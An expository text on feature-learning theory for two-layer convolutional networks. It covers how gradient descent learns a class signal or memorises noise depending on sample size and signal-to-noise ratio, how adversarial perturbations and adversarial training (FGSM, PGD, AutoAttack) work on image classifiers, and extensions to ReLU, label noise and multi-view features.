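# How gradient training learns class features under noise, and how adversarial training changes them

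## Background: features, patches, adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

A neural network that classifies images must learn which parts of an image matter, given only training images and their class labels. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The patterns that the network comes to rely on are its features. In feature-learning theory, a branch of machine-learning theory, researchers prove which features gradient descent learns, and under what conditions, for small networks and simplified data.

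A network can match every training label by memorizing accidental details of each image, and then it fails on new images. A network that learns patterns that do predict the class can still be easy to fool. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small for a person to notice can flip a network's answer. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it. This helps only partly, and theorists disagree about how it affects the features the network learns.

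### Filters and gradient descent

Most of the proofs concern a network with two layers. The first layer is a set of filters, also called neurons. Each filter is a weight vector w of d numbers. It takes a piece of input x of the same length and computes the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The inner product is large when x points the same way as w, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. An activation function σ then transforms this number. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The second layer adds some of the results and subtracts the others.

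Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, write out a typical case. The input has two pieces, x₁ and x₂, the label y is +1 or −1, and each label j has m filters of its own:

f(x) = F₊₁(x) − F₋₁(x), where F_j(x) = (1/m) Σ_r [σ(⟨w_{j,r}, x₁⟩) + σ(⟨w_{j,r}, x₂⟩)].

The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Only the filters learn, and the signs in the second layer stay fixed.

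The loss measures the network's error. For one example it is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is close to zero when the output has the right sign and a large size. Gradient descent computes how the average loss L over the training set changes with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. Each step changes w to w − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. In this network, each training example adds a multiple of its own pieces to a filter if it belongs to the filter's class, and subtracts a multiple of them if it does not. The multiple is larger for examples that the network still gets wrong, and it is zero for any piece on which the filter's activation is zero.

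A trained filter is therefore its random starting point plus a weighted sum of training pieces. A neuron has learned a feature when that sum points along the feature's direction, making the inner product of filter and feature much larger than it was at the random start.

### Patches

Theorists divide the input into equal-sized pieces called patches. The network applies every filter to every patch, as convolutional networks for images do. Suppose each image has two patches of four numbers, and the class signal is the vector (2, 0, 0, 0). An image of class +1 has this vector in one patch, and an image of class −1 has (−2, 0, 0, 0). The other patch contains random noise that is independent of the label. In the first training image, which is of class +1, the noise patch happens to be (0, 0.9, −1.2, 0.5).

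The filter (1, 0, 0, 0) has inner product 2 with the signal patch and 0 with the noise patch. A filter that copies the noise, (0, 0.9, −1.2, 0.5), has inner product 0 with the signal patch and 2.5 with the noise patch. Either filter classifies this image correctly if its output counts towards class +1. On a new image of class +1 whose noise patch is (0, −0.3, 0.8, 1.0), the first filter gives 2 again, but the second gives −0.73, which the ReLU turns into zero.

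Gradient descent does not initially favour the better filter. Suppose the network has one filter, with a plus sign, a ReLU and the small starting value (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), and we train it for one step on the first image with learning rate 0.1. The filter's inner products are initially 0.2 with the signal patch and 0.09 with the noise patch. Both are positive, so the step adds a multiple of each patch to the filter, moving it towards both the signal and the noise and raising the inner products to about 0.37 and 0.20. Over a whole training set, the signal has the advantage of appearing in every image, while each noise patch appears only once, but the noise patches may be much longer vectors than the signal.

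Theorists like the model because it contains two ways of fitting the same labels, only one of which carries over to new data, and both appear as inner products that they can track from step to step in a proof. As Cao and colleagues note, when patches have more dimensions than there are training examples, a classifier can fit the whole training set using only the noise, yet do no better than chance on new images.

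The model loosely resembles real photographs. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, argue that with small filters, the parts a person would point to, such as a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, fill only a few patches, and that most other patches look like random noise. However, the pixel values of real ears vary between images, and a real background often gives information about the class. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, use a richer version of the model in which each class has several features, some of which are missing from some images. They support this with ten separately trained networks that recognised cars by different cues.

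Simpler models than these exist, but they don't explain why ordinary training fails to produce robust networks. Li and Li point to earlier work on linear classifiers and data from Gaussian clouds, where ordinary and adversarial training learn the same direction if perturbations are measured by Euclidean length. Ordinary training would then already be robust, which is not true of real networks.

### When hidden weights barely move

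Another body of proofs about network training gets by without asking which features the filters acquire. Suppose a network is so wide, or its output so scaled, that tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training labels. One can then replace the network by its linear approximation around the random starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩.

The gradients at the start of training now act as the features, so the features are set before training begins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the whole course of training depends on the matrix of inner products between these gradients, K(i, j) = ⟨∇f(xᵢ), ∇f(xⱼ)⟩, called the neural tangent kernel. An entry is large when a step that changes the prediction on example i also changes the prediction on example j. With squared error and very small steps, the vector r of training errors changes at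 a rate proportional to −Kr, so the errors shrink exponentially as long as K has no zero eigenvalue. The proofs extend this result to the real network by showing that the errors shrink fast enough to keep the weights near their starting values, which keeps K well behaved and so keeps the errors shrinking.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this lazy training. They showed that it comes from scale and is not specific to neural networks. Almost any model whose output starts near zero will train lazily if that output is multiplied by a large enough factor. They also showed that lazy training can hurt performance on new data. In one experiment, they trained a network on data generated by another network with three neurons. When the trained network's weights started small, its filters turned towards the directions of the three neurons that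 generated the data. When its weights started large, it also reached almost zero training loss, but its filters hardly moved, and in 100 dimensions it did worse on new data as the starting weights grew. Image networks also did worse when pushed into the lazy regime, performing no better than some classical linear methods.

A theory in which hidden weights stay close to their initial values explains little about which features a network learns, and Zhao lists representation learning and robustness among the things it does not fully explain. Feature-learning analysis instead tracks how the filters change during training. Cao and colleagues start from small random weights and track each filter's inner product with the signal and with every noise patch, which takes their result outside the kernel regime. Their argument is less general because it needs data constructed so that those inner products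 can be tracked.

The boundary between lazy training and feature learning depends partly on how features are defined. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition under which features evolve during lazy training, but acknowledges that in a network with one hidden layer, the hidden layer's outputs stay random and fixed. The patch proofs use a narrower definition, in which a feature is a direction that the filter weights come to point along.

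### Perturbations and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial perturbation of an input x is a small vector δ that makes the network misclassify x + δ. Here, small means that the norm of δ is at most ε, the perturbation radius. Most papers use the l-infinity norm or the l2 norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ, so bounding it limits the change to each number in the input separately. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so bounding it limits the overall size of the change, which the adversary can concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many.

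The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The most common limit on perturbations is an l-infinity radius of 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the adversary may shift each number by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The usual l2 radius is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This limit is tighter, because a perturbation that changes every number by 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the standard l-infinity radius is 4/255. These settings were still the reference in 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models.

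Such tiny changes can matter because their effects add up. A filter that reads a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights. If each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, shifting every input by 8/255 with random signs typically moves the inner product by only about 0.02, because most of the shifts cancel. If the signs are chosen so that every shift pushes the inner product in the same harmful direction, it moves by 0.96. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to this effect, conjecturing that networks are too linear to resist them.

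Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius ε. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because "no change" is one of the allowed perturbations. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses this by writing robust error as the sum of ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The inequality compares two scores of the same network, so it doesn't establish whether training for robustness must lower clean accuracy.

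Nobody can try every perturbation. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out, so researchers run attacks and count the survivors. A successful attack proves a failure, while a failed one proves nothing, which makes the reported number an upper bound. Three attacks recur:

- The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, takes one step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which pushes every number in the input by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss. It measures resistance to a single linear guess at the worst perturbation.
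- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, whenever it leaves the allowed region, moves back to the nearest point inside. It measures resistance to a sustained search by gradients.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four attacks in turn, including self-tuning versions of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail.

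AutoAttack exists because PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to a loss whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and in all but two cases robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

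### Adversarial training

Clean training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with a problem in two layers:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an example, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it.

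One training step on CIFAR-10 in their recipe, with colour values on the 0–255 scale, goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the radius of 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. Shift every colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original. Do this seven times.
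3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and take one ordinary gradient descent step on the weights.

Each weight update changes the network slightly, so the attack starts from scratch on the next batch. Each update needs seven extra gradient computations, so the method takes several times as much computation as clean training.

Step 3 might not lower the inner maximum, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers this maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

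The strength of the inner attack matters. When they trained with the one-step attack at large radii, the network overfitted to that attack's narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Li and Li's theory uses a one-step attack before each update because it is easier to analyse, so the adversary in their proof is weaker than those practitioners train against.

In the two-layer patch network, the weight update has the same form in clean and adversarial training. Each example adds or subtracts multiples of its patches. In adversarial training these patches are perturbed, so whatever the attack removes from a patch is also missing from the filter's update.

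## How gradient descent learns a class signal among noisy patches

Signal and noise both build up in the filters from the first step of training, and the trained network works on new images only if the signal builds up fast enough. Cao and colleagues proved when this happens. It depends mainly on the number of training examples, n, and on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of a noise patch.

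Noise memorisation means fitting the training labels using the noise specific to each training example, which new images do not share. Overfitting is benign when a model that fits the training data perfectly, including its noise, still predicts well on new data, and harmful when it predicts poorly.

### The data and the network

Each image has two patches of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One patch is y·μ, where μ is a fixed signal vector. The other is noise ξ, a Gaussian vector with standard deviation σ_p in every direction perpendicular to μ and no component along μ. The length of ξ is close to σ_p√d when d is large, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d). With d = 400 and σ_p = 1, the noise patch is about 20 long, and a signal of length 4 gives an SNR of 0.2.

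Anyone who knows μ can classify the images perfectly, even if the signal is very weak. The inner product of μ with the signal patch is +‖μ‖² or −‖μ‖², depending on the class, and its inner product with the noise patch is zero. The network, however, has to learn μ from n labelled images.

The network is the two-layer one described earlier, with m filters for each class. Its activation function is σ(z) = max(0, z)^q, with q greater than 2. For positive z, the slope is q·z^(q−1), or 3z² when q = 3. Gradient descent multiplies each patch's contribution to a filter's update by this slope, so a filter learns faster from patches to which it already responds strongly.

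The filters start as random Gaussian vectors whose entries have a small standard deviation σ₀. A filter's inner product with the signal μ is then typically about σ₀‖μ‖, and its inner product with a noise patch ξ is about σ₀‖ξ‖. If ‖ξ‖ is five times ‖μ‖, the inner product with the noise patch starts about five times as large as the one with the signal.

### Splitting each filter into signal and noise

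Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of training patches to a filter. Cao and colleagues use this to write every filter of class j, at every step, as

w = w₀ + j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖².

In this signal-noise decomposition, w₀ is the filter's random initial weight vector, γ is its signal coefficient, and ρᵢ is its noise coefficient for training example i. Each filter has one γ and n values of ρ, so the proof can track n + 1 numbers per filter instead of d weights.

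Dividing by the squared lengths makes γ exactly the amount by which training has raised the filter's inner product with j·μ. Each ρᵢ is approximately the change in the filter's inner product with ξᵢ. In the earlier one-step example, γ was about 0.17 and ρ about 0.11.

The ρ values are approximate because noise patches from different images are not quite perpendicular. The inner product of two random patches is roughly 1/√d of their squared length. One inner product this small is negligible, but a filter may contain n noise patches, and their combined interference can reach n/√d. This is one reason the proof needs d to be much larger than n².

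Substituting the decomposition into gradient descent gives a separate rule for each coefficient. In one step with learning rate η,

- γ rises by (η/nm)·‖μ‖²·Σᵢ gᵢ·σ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩);
- ρᵢ rises by (η/nm)·‖ξᵢ‖²·gᵢ·σ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩) if example i belongs to the filter's class, and falls by the same amount if it does not.

The factor gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ·f(xᵢ))) measures how badly the network does on example i. It is ½ when the output is zero and approaches zero as the network becomes more confident in the correct label.

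The signal's one advantage is that the rule for γ sums over all the examples, while the rule for ρᵢ contains only example i.

Under these rules, γ never decreases and each ρᵢ moves in only one direction. The raw inner products are less regular, because a change in one noise coefficient slightly changes the inner products with all the other noise patches. The negative ρᵢ are also limited in size, because once a filter's inner product with a noise patch from the opposite class drops below zero, the activation is zero and the updates from that patch stop.

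The random initialization determines which filters learn the signal. If a class +1 filter starts with a positive inner product with μ, it responds to the signal in class +1 images, and each update strengthens this response. If the inner product is negative, the filter responds to the signal patch −μ in class −1 images. The updates then push it towards μ, which shrinks this response until the slope of the activation is almost zero and learning stalls. With enough filters, each class will almost certainly have some that start with a positive inner product with that class's signal, and the theorem requires only one such filter per class.

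### The race between the coefficients

A rough calculation gives the condition under which the signal wins. Take a filter of class +1, and let a be its inner product with μ and b its inner product with the noise patch of one class +1 image. Suppose that both are small and positive. Early in training the network's outputs are close to zero, so every gᵢ is about ½. About n/2 of the examples belong to class +1. The update rules then give, per step,

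- growth in a ≈ (ηq/4m)·‖μ‖²·a^(q−1);
- growth in b ≈ (ηq/2nm)·‖ξ‖²·b^(q−1).

Each inner product grows in proportion to its own (q−1)th power. The gradient is an average over n examples, and about n/2 of them contribute to the signal's growth in the same direction, so the signal's growth rate doesn't depend on n. Only one example contributes to the growth of a noise inner product, so that rate is divided by n.

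A quantity that starts at a₀ and grows at the rate c·a^(q−1) reaches constant size after a time of about 1/((q−2)·c·a₀^(q−2)). Nearly all of this time passes while the quantity is still small, and the final rise is abrupt. With starting values of σ₀‖μ‖ for the signal and σ₀‖ξ‖ for the noise, the two times are

- signal: 4m / (ηq(q−2)·σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q) steps;
- noise: 2nm / (ηq(q−2)·σ₀^(q−2)·‖ξ‖^q) steps.

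Dividing the noise time by the signal time gives ½·n·(‖μ‖/‖ξ‖)^q, or ½·n·SNR^q. The learning rate, the number of filters and the scale of the starting weights cancel. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the network learns the signal when n·SNR^q is greater than 1 and memorises noise when it is less than 1. Cao and colleagues derive the same condition from rigorous upper and lower bounds on the two times.

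Of the q powers of the patch's length, two come from the squared length in the update rule, because a longer patch moves the filter further and also raises the inner product more for a given movement. The other q − 2 come from the start of training, when a longer patch already has a larger inner product with the random filter.

Suppose q = 3 and SNR = 0.2, so SNR³ = 0.008. With 1,000 training images, n·SNR³ is 8 and the network should learn the signal. With 50 images, it is 0.4 and the network should memorise the noise. The table uses the approximate growth equations for a signal of length 1, noise patches of length 5 and σ₀ = 0.01, so the inner products start at 0.01 for the signal and 0.05 for the noise. One unit of time is m/η steps.

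| | n = 1,000 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| n·SNR³ | 8 | 0.4 |
| Time for the signal's inner product to reach 1 | 132 | 132 |
| Time for the noise's inner product to reach 1 | 507 | 25 |
| Faster to reach 1 | signal | noise |
| Size of the slower inner product at that moment | 0.066 | 0.012 |

With 1,000 images, the inner product with a noise patch has grown only from 0.05 to 0.066 by the time the signal's inner product reaches 1. With 50 images, the signal's inner product has barely changed when the noise inner product starts growing rapidly. In that case the two growth equations happen to have the same constant, 0.75, so the noise inner product becomes large first only because it starts larger.

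Extra data can make up for a weak signal, but a lot of it is needed. With q = 3, halving the signal's length means the network needs eight times as many images to stay on the same side of the threshold. An attack that shortens the signal during adversarial training could therefore move a network across the threshold into memorisation.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't meet the theorems' explicit conditions. For q = 3, the proof that the signal wins requires n·SNR³ to exceed 4,096 times an unspecified constant and several logarithmic terms, so a value of 8 is far too small. The rough calculation puts the tie at n·SNR³ = 2, or 250 images, because only half of the images belong to the filter's class. The theory predicts how the threshold scales with n and SNR, but not the exact number of images for a particular network.

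The large gap between winner and loser depends on q being greater than 2. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* that such an activation makes filters with different starting weights learn at different speeds, so a leading filter can dominate. With an ordinary ReLU, every active filter has the same slope, so their version of the theorem needs a different argument.

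### The two theorems

Both theorems assume the following:

- The dimension d is very large, at least of order m⁴n⁴ when q = 3, up to logarithmic factors. For q of 4 or more, m²n⁴ is enough.
- The number of examples n and the number of filters m are both at least some power of log d.
- The learning rate is at most of order 1/‖μ‖² or 1/‖ξ‖², whichever is smaller.
- The starting weights are small, but not too small. For q = 3, σ₀ lies between n/√d and 1/(m²n), with both limits multiplied by the smaller of 1/‖μ‖ and 1/‖ξ‖.

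The upper limit on σ₀ keeps the initial outputs near zero, so every example contributes about equally to the gradient at the start of training. The lower limit matters for noise memorisation, which requires a filter's initial inner product with a noise patch to be larger than the interference from all the other noise patches. For q = 3, some σ₀ satisfies both limits only if d is at least about m⁴n⁴, which is the same as the dimension condition.

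The positive theorem covers the case where n·SNR^q is larger than a logarithmic factor. With probability at least 1 − 1/d, gradient descent then reaches a network with these properties:

- For each class, at least one filter has a signal coefficient γ of constant size.
- Every noise coefficient is still of order σ₀‖ξ‖, about the size of the random inner products at the start.
- The training loss is at most ε, where ε is any target chosen in advance.
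- The test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²).

The last term is negligible even for modest n. General-purpose bounds on the gap between training and test loss shrink only as 1/√n in this setting, and their logarithmic factors can make them useless when n is much smaller than d. This result is sharper because its proof analyzes gradient descent on this kind of data.

The negative theorem covers the case where 1/(n·SNR^q) is larger than a logarithmic factor. The training loss again falls to ε, but for every training example, some filter of the right class now has a noise coefficient of constant size. All the signal coefficients stay at most of order σ₀‖μ‖, the scale of the random start, up to logarithmic factors. The test loss is at least 0.1, however small the training loss becomes.

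We therefore can't tell from the training loss which solution gradient descent has found. Neither theorem applies in a band of values around n·SNR^q = 1, between the two cases. The band is narrow in theory because its edges differ only by logarithmic factors, but the constants in the proof make it wide for networks of practical size.

The positive theorem shows "overfitting" only in a loose sense. The network could have memorised every training example, but its noise coefficients hardly grow as its training loss approaches zero, and the data contains no wrong labels for it to fit. Kou and colleagues add randomly flipped labels, which the network can fit only by using the noise patches, so their setting is closer to the usual meaning of benign overfitting.

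The negative theorem is also about loss, which can be high even when few predictions are wrong. A network that gives the right sign with very little confidence has a loss of almost 0.69 on every image, yet makes no mistakes. The noise coefficients make this implausible here, but the theorem does not bound the share of wrong predictions. Kou and colleagues do bound that share in their setting.

### How the proof works

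The update rules are coupled because every coefficient's growth depends on the factors gᵢ, each gᵢ depends on the network's output, and the output depends on every filter. Cao and colleagues handle this by splitting training into two stages.

In the first stage, the outputs are small and every gᵢ stays between two positive constants. Replacing the gᵢ with these constants separates the signal's growth from the noise's growth, and the two can then be compared almost as above. The proof of the positive theorem finds a time by which the largest signal coefficient in each class must have reached 2, and a longer period during which no noise coefficient can exceed half of σ₀‖ξ‖. The condition on n·SNR^q ensures that these signal coefficients reach 2 well before the longer period ends.

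In the second stage, the network starts to classify the training examples correctly and the gᵢ shrink, so the simple growth equations no longer hold. The proof must then show that the loss keeps falling and that the learned noise stays smaller than the learned signal.

To show that the loss falls, the proof compares the current weights W with a reference network W*, made by adding a large multiple of the signal to the starting weights. The loss is not a convex function of the weights, so the standard guarantee that gradient descent approaches a good solution is not available. However, multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies the output by c^q, which implies that ⟨∇f, W⟩ = q·f. Together with the signal already learned in the first stage, this is enough to prove that

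‖W_t − W*‖² − ‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² ≥ η·((2q − 1)·L(W_t) − ε),

where L is the training loss. While the loss is above ε, each step brings the weights closer to W* by at least a fixed amount. The squared distance at the start of the second stage is at most of order m³/‖μ‖², and it can't fall below zero. The loss must therefore drop below ε within about m³/(ηε‖μ‖²) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

The same inequality also limits how much the noise coefficients can grow. Summing it over the second stage bounds the sum of all the training losses during that stage, and each gᵢ is at most the loss on example i, so the total further growth of the coefficients is bounded too. The proof shows that they stay within twice their bound from the end of the first stage, so they are no larger than σ₀‖ξ‖.

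A new image has the same signal patch as the training images of its class. Except with tiny probability, its noise patch has an inner product of at most ½ with every filter, so the noise can change the output only slightly. The test loss is therefore at most a constant multiple of the training loss, plus a small term for the rare images whose noise exceeds this bound.

The proof of the negative theorem follows the same plan with the roles of signal and noise exchanged. Each training example's noise reaches constant size before the signal has grown much, and the reference network contains noise patches instead of the signal. A new noise patch is almost perpendicular to all the memorised ones, so on at least half of new images neither class's filters produce a large output. The loss on such an image is at least log(1 + 1/e), about 0.31, which gives the theorem's lower bound of 0.1 on the average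 loss.

### The simulations

Cao and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with patches of 400 numbers. They used a network with q = 3 and m = 10, and varied the number of training images from 1 to 100 and the SNR from 0 to 1. In every setting, 50 rounds of gradient descent brought the training loss below 0.05. The loss on 100 test images was high when there were few training images and the signal was weak. It fell as the number of training images or the SNR increased, with a visible boundary between the regions of high and low test loss.

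These experiments are far outside the range that the theorems cover. With m = 10 and n = 100, the dimension condition requires d of around 10¹², but the experiments used 400. The transition therefore seems to need much weaker assumptions than the proof does. However, the researchers compared a map of test losses with a sketch of the predicted regions only by eye. Almost any theory of learning would predict that more data and a stronger signal help. The distinctive prediction is that the required number of images grows like 1/SNR^q, and the researchers did not estimate this exponent.

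They also ran an experiment on MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They multiplied the pixel values by a factor between 0.01 and 0.2 to weaken the digit, then added Gaussian noise to a border five pixels wide, which covers 460 of the 784 pixels. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and ordinary ReLUs on 3,000 to 7,500 of these images for 2,000 passes through the data. The training loss was again below 0.05 in every setting, and the test loss again fell from high to low as the digits became stronger or the number of training images grew.

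This network breaks several of the theory's assumptions. Its patches overlap, its activation has q = 1, and the digit sometimes extends into the noisy border. The result suggests that signal and noise also compete outside the two-patch model. It is weaker evidence for the exact threshold, because the scaling factor is only a proxy for the SNR, which has no precise value for a real image.

### What the model simplifies

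The fixed signal is probably the most important idealisation. Every image of class +1 contains exactly the same vector μ, so all the examples push the filters in the same direction. If the class instead had ten equally common appearances, with perpendicular signal vectors, only a tenth of its examples would contribute to learning each signal, and by the same rough calculation the network would need ten times as many images to learn them all. Real objects vary continuously in shape, position and lighting, so it is hard to say how many examples share one signal.

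The model assumes that the noise is exactly perpendicular to the signal, so noise patches neither help nor hinder signal learning directly. This is a mild assumption for Gaussian noise, since a random vector of 400 numbers typically has only about 5% of its length along any given direction, and Kou and colleagues do without it. The model also assumes that the noise is independent of the label. This assumption is stronger, because an image's background can be informative about its label, and a network that relies on the background may do well on test images from the same source. The model cannot represent such a feature, because everything in it is either perfectly reliable or useless.

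The output layer stays fixed during training, so each filter belongs to one class from the start and the output can grow only if the filters grow. In an ordinary network, training also adjusts the output weights, which could strengthen a filter's influence or even switch it to the other class. Comparing the two coefficients does not account for these changes. Cao and colleagues list the restriction to two layers as a limitation and suggest deep convolutional networks for future work.

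The classification problem is also simple enough for a linear classifier, because a single inner product with μ separates the classes perfectly. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2024) notes that most analyses of benign overfitting share this restriction, and extends the theory to a problem that no linear classifier can solve because the class depends on a combination of features.

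Finally, the theorems require far more dimensions than real images have. Even for 50 training images and 10 filters per class, m⁴n⁴ is about 60 billion, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Such a large d keeps the noise patches nearly perpendicular and gives the network far more weights than training examples. Practical networks often have a smaller surplus of weights, which can affect whether overfitting is benign. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* describes a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, that overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. It also shows theoretically that benign overfitting can fail if some labels are wrong and the number of weights is not much larger than the number of examples.

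## How activation, label noise, multiple features and the optimiser change what is learned

The n·SNR^q threshold applies to one kind of network, trained by plain gradient descent on correctly labelled data with a single feature per class. Other researchers have changed these assumptions one at a time, and each change moves the threshold. With an ordinary ReLU, a network can memorise every noise patch and still classify new images almost perfectly.

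### Plain ReLU and wrong labels

Kou and colleagues keep the two-patch images and the two-layer network, but use an ordinary ReLU and let the noise point in any direction, including along the signal. Each label is wrong with probability p, but the signal patch still matches the true class. Test labels are wrong at the same rate, so no classifier can have a test error below p.

They prove that gradient descent fits the whole training set, wrong labels included. The result on new images depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ_p⁴d:

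- if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d));
- if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are unspecified constants. The ratio of the two sides is n·d·SNR⁴, so if the signal's length is halved, the network needs sixteen times as many images, compared with eight times for q = 3.

With an ordinary ReLU, growth does not accelerate, so a race between the signal and noise coefficients no longer explains the outcome. Kou and colleagues show that in every filter, throughout training, the signal coefficient γ stays within a constant factor of SNR² times the sum of the positive noise coefficients. The factor SNR² comes from the squared lengths ‖μ‖² and ‖ξ‖² in the update rules. The relationship holds because a noise patch that activates a filter of its own class continues to activate it for the rest of training.

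A rough calculation then gives the threshold. Suppose each of the n noise coefficients has reached ρ, so the signal coefficient γ is about n·SNR²·ρ. A new noise patch is nearly perpendicular to each memorised one, but the n small overlaps have random signs and add up to about ρ·√(n/d). The signal exceeds this interference when n·SNR² > √(n/d), or equivalently n·d·SNR⁴ > 1.

For example, with 20 training images, d = 10,000, σ_p = 1 and a signal of length 10, the SNR is 0.1 and n·SNR³ is only 0.02. A network with q = 3 should therefore memorise noise and fail on new images. The ReLU network also memorises noise, responding with ρ to a training image's noise patch and only 0.2ρ to the signal. On a new image, however, the memorised patches contribute only about 0.045ρ, so the signal determines the prediction.

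This is benign overfitting in the full sense. The theorem requires d to be well above n‖μ‖²/σ_p², which makes n·SNR² small, so the network fits its training images mainly through their noise and its outputs on new images are small. It usually classifies new images correctly but with low confidence, so its test loss stays high while its test error is close to p.

Wrong labels create a separate difficulty because a mislabelled image pushes the filters towards −μ. If one label in ten is wrong, the nine correctly labelled images outweigh the mislabelled one as long as all ten have similar factors gᵢ, which measure how badly the network does on each example. But a network that has begun to learn the signal does worst on the mislabelled images, so their factors could become much larger than the rest. Kou and colleagues prove that the factors stay within a constant ratio of each other. An example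 that the network fits less well has a larger gᵢ, so its noise coefficient grows faster until the network fits it about as well as the others. The argument works only if the probability p of a wrong label is below some unspecified constant.

In a simulation with 20 images, 100 dimensions, a signal of length 5 and p = 0.1, the test error fell to 0.1, the best possible value, as the training loss approached zero. The gap between the best-fitted and worst-fitted training examples stayed below 6, which is consistent with the claim that the gap is bounded. But a gap of 6 would allow one gᵢ to be about 400 times another, so the simulation doesn't confirm that correct labels outweigh wrong ones for the reason given in the proof.

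Two later papers relax the data model further. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) allows the rate of wrong labels to differ between classes. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) drops the assumption that noise is independent of the label, citing evidence that noise in real datasets varies by class. Its noise patches are random vectors multiplied by a matrix that depends on the class. These patches can contain information about the class, so fitting them is not always pure memorisation.

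### Several features per class

When a class has more than one feature, a network can fit the labels without learning all of them. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* illustrates this with two classes and four features, where v₁ and v₂ belong to class 1 and v₃ and v₄ belong to class 2. Of the class 1 images, 80% contain both v₁ and v₂, 10% contain only v₁, and 10% contain only v₂. Class 2 follows the same pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call images with both features multi-view and the rest single-view. For example, a photograph of a car from the front, with its wheels hidden, is single-view.

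The network's activation is a smoothed ReLU, which behaves like a power of its input near zero, so small differences in the random initialisation again grow into large ones. Suppose the network learns v₁ before v₂. It soon classifies all the images containing v₁ correctly by a wide margin, so these images, including the 80% of all images that contain both features, almost stop contributing to the gradient. The network could still learn v₂ from the 10% of images that contain only v₂, but they are too few, so it memorises their noise instead. It finishes with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy.

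The formal theorem assumes a large number of classes, k, and roughly k^0.2 single-view training images per class, which would be two or three with 100 classes. A single network's test error is then between 49% and 51% of the 
share of images that are single-view, so if 10% of all images are single-view, its test error is about 5%.

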